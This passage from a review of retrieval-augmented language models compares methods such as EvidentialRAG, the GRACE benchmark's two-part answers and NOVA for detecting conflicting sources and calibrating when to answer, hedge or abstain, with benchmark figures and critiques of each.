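Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, take a different approach, in which a small model reads each retrieved passage separately and scores how much evidence it gives for each candidate answer. With M candidate answers, the scores become shares that add up to 1:

support for an answer = its evidence ÷ (total evidence + M)

undecided share = M ÷ (total evidence + M)

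If there are two candidate answers and a passage gives 8 units of evidence for the first, the support for that answer is 0.8 and the undecided share is 0.2. An irrelevant passage gives no evidence, so the undecided share is 1.

The system then combines the passages. Suppose one passage gives 0.8 to the first answer and another gives 0.8 to the second. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An older rule would discard this conflict and rescale what remains, which can give high confidence in one answer even when strong sources disagree. Hossain and colleagues instead add 60% of the conflict to the undecided share. The remainder goes to the answers in proportion to their unopposed support.

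| Two passages | First answer | Second answer | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the first answer | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Each supports a different answer | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

A larger model answers directly if the undecided share is below 0.35, must explain that the sources disagree if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is 0.65 or higher. This design makes expressed doubt follow the conflict between sources, provided that the small model scores the passages well.

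On CRAG benchmark questions with ambiguous or unreliable evidence, the system had an ECE of 0.122, compared with 0.245 for ordinary RAG. This ECE is based on the support the system calculated for its answers, not on confidence it stated to users. Its responses acknowledged the disagreement without committing to one side in 51.2% of conflicting cases, compared with 12.1% for ordinary RAG, and the share of responses containing an unsupported claim fell from 68.4% to 34.8%.

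The system's refusals and non-committal answers were justified 72.5% of the time, and it gave them in 68.3% of the cases that called for them. For ordinary RAG, the figures were 15.2% and 8.4%. Hossain and colleagues also report a combined score (F1) of 71.5, but the system's two percentages give 70.3. Averaging over repeated runs can't explain the difference, because an average of F1 scores can't exceed the F1 calculated from the average percentages.

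The next table compares how often the systems abstained on the CRAG questions and on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions without deliberate conflicts. Self-RAG evaluates the passages it retrieves and its own answers, and Corrective RAG checks whether the search returned good documents.

| System | Abstained, CRAG | Abstained, MuSiQue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 5.2% | 2.1% | 3.1 points |
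| Self-RAG | 18.4% | 8.4% | 10.0 points |
| Corrective RAG | 25.1% | 12.5% | 12.6 points |
| EvidentialRAG | 39.2% | 5.2% | 34.0 points |

EvidentialRAG abstained most when the evidence was poor but less often than Corrective RAG when the evidence was coherent, so general caution doesn't explain its results. However, the two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is not a matched control.

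The undecided share in these formulas also doesn't distinguish conflict from weak evidence. If the only relevant passage leaves 0.4 undecided, the system will ask for an explanation of a disagreement that doesn't exist. The formulas count copies as independent evidence, so duplicating a passage with 0.8 support raises the total to 0.96. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all sources as equally reliable.

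The order of the passages also matters, because the system adds them one at a time. With three equally strong passages, two for one answer and one against it, the undecided share is 0.22 if the opposing passage comes first or second, and the system answers directly. If the opposing passage comes last, the share is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement.

### The same question with true, false and mixed facts

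*Don't Pick a Winner* introduces GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which come from the database Wikidata. This design is close to a matched control. One version has the correct facts, another lacks a fact needed for the answer, a third replaces that fact with a false one, and a fourth includes both the true fact and the false one.

One method has a model write short notes on the question six times, drawing on what it learned in training. Learned facts tend to recur across the notes more than guesses do, so a small trained program uses the repetition, among other clues, to set how confidently each note is worded. The model then gives a two-part answer that separates the supplied facts from what it learned in training, such as "According to the provided information, the stadium is Wembley. As far as I know, it is Old Trafford." It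 also labels the relation between the two parts, using labels that include "conflict".

| Facts supplied | Conflict reported, Qwen3.5-35B | Conflict reported, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Needed fact missing | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| False fact instead of the true one | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| True and false facts together | 38.8% | 30.5% |

Both models reported conflict far more often when a false fact replaced the true one, which is a context-memory conflict. The supplied facts contradict one another only in the last row, where the rate was just 26 points higher for Qwen and 16 points higher for Llama than with the correct facts.

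Part of this difference comes from the label, which compares the supplied facts as a whole with the model's knowledge. If the model picks the true fact out of a mixed set, the two parts of its answer agree and it has no conflict to report. The user then gets a correct answer but doesn't learn that the evidence conflicted.

When given only the false fact, Qwen gave a wrong answer without a warning in 11.1% of cases, compared with 69.2% for a plain version of the same model. But the plain version was limited to short answers, which left no room for a warning. A fairer comparison would have invited it to mention any disagreement.

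The wording of the second part of the answer was also informative when it included a hedge or an expression of confidence.

| Wording | Qwen answers | Accuracy | Llama answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

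Accuracy fell as the wording became less confident, as it should. However, about two thirds of Qwen's answers and 29% of Llama's had no wording to show confidence or doubt, although the prompt asked for it. Only about 60% of these plain answers were right, yet readers tend to trust plain answers at least as much as confident ones.

Some applications need a single answer. For these, another trained program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right. It then adjusts the candidates that come from the supplied facts according to a prior, the developer's estimate of how often those facts can be trusted:

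adjusted odds = original odds × (odds for the developer's prior ÷ odds for a prior of 25%)

The facts were correct in a quarter of the selector's training cases, so the formula divides by the odds for 25%. If the selector gives an answer a 50% chance and the developer puts the chance that the facts are correct at 75%, the odds rise ninefold and the answer's probability becomes 90%. If the developer puts that chance at 10%, the answer's probability falls to 25%. The system abstains unless some answer's probability exceeds 50%.

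With the prior set correctly, the selector's expected calibration error (ECE) on GRACE was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.054 for Llama. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was 45.3 for Qwen and 35.0 for Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. However, setting the prior correctly requires knowing how often the sources are right, and developers rarely know this.

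### False alarms and extra computation

In the two-part answers, the model sometimes reported a conflict even though the supplied facts were correct. These false alarms warned users about answers that were wrong only about 15% of the time. When the facts were correct, the notes lowered Qwen's score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 68.6 to 64.3 but raised Llama's.

In the reinforcement-learning study, 17% of the answers that triggered a search were already right. Searching in those cases takes some unnecessary time, but abstaining would leave the user without an answer. The same signal can therefore be good enough for deciding when to search but too unreliable for deciding when to abstain.

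More abstention doesn't guarantee fewer errors. When Hossain and colleagues lowered both of their thresholds, abstention on the CRAG questions rose from 39.2% to 48.5%, and so did the share of responses with unsupported claims, from 34.8% to 38.2%. Raising the thresholds reduced both rates. Lower thresholds also turn some direct answers into accounts of a disagreement, which are longer and may contain unsupported claims.

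The methods differ in when they require extra computation. NOVA and reinforcement learning need it mainly during training. The trained model then states its confidence in a single response, but only someone who can retrain the model can use these methods. EvidentialRAG took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG. The two-part method took 5.2 seconds with Qwen and 6.3 with Llama. Writing the notes once instead of six times cut these times to 3.7 and 5.3 seconds but lowered the overall scores by 3 to 4 points. The best version of the rewriting method needs 20 answers to every question before choosing a hedge, but it works even when only the model's text is available.

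### Conflicts unlike those in training

Like the calibrators from 2022, the two-part method did poorly on unfamiliar material in tests. Its developers had fixed the system and their predictions before running these tests. One test used ClashEval, a set of questions with text passages, and 89% of the passages contained altered information. Llama's selector, trained on database facts, gave its answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were right.

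An earlier version of the selector failed on new types of question. It had learned from questions with one missing fact, where the answer often appears in the model's notes. On Mintaka, a set of more varied questions, it chose an answer from the notes 493 times and was right in 14.6% of those cases. For example, it answered "Mississippi River" to a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. The researchers fixed this by restricting the candidates and training on more types of question, which requires labelled examples for each new use.

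The method also depends on the model knowing something useful. On housing law questions, which the models got wrong 60% of the time without documents, Qwen scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain version.

NOVA held up better when the documents changed. With passages from a real search program instead of artificial ones, average ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.300, the 39% reduction Liu and colleagues report. But this result combines all the retrieved passages, whether or not they conflicted, and the conflicts in NOVA's training paired a correct answer with an invented wrong one. When documents disagree because the question is ambiguous, NOVA's first rule may be the wrong response. Given pages about colleges in the two Rochesters, a model that falls back on its memory may confidently answer for one city without telling the user there are two.
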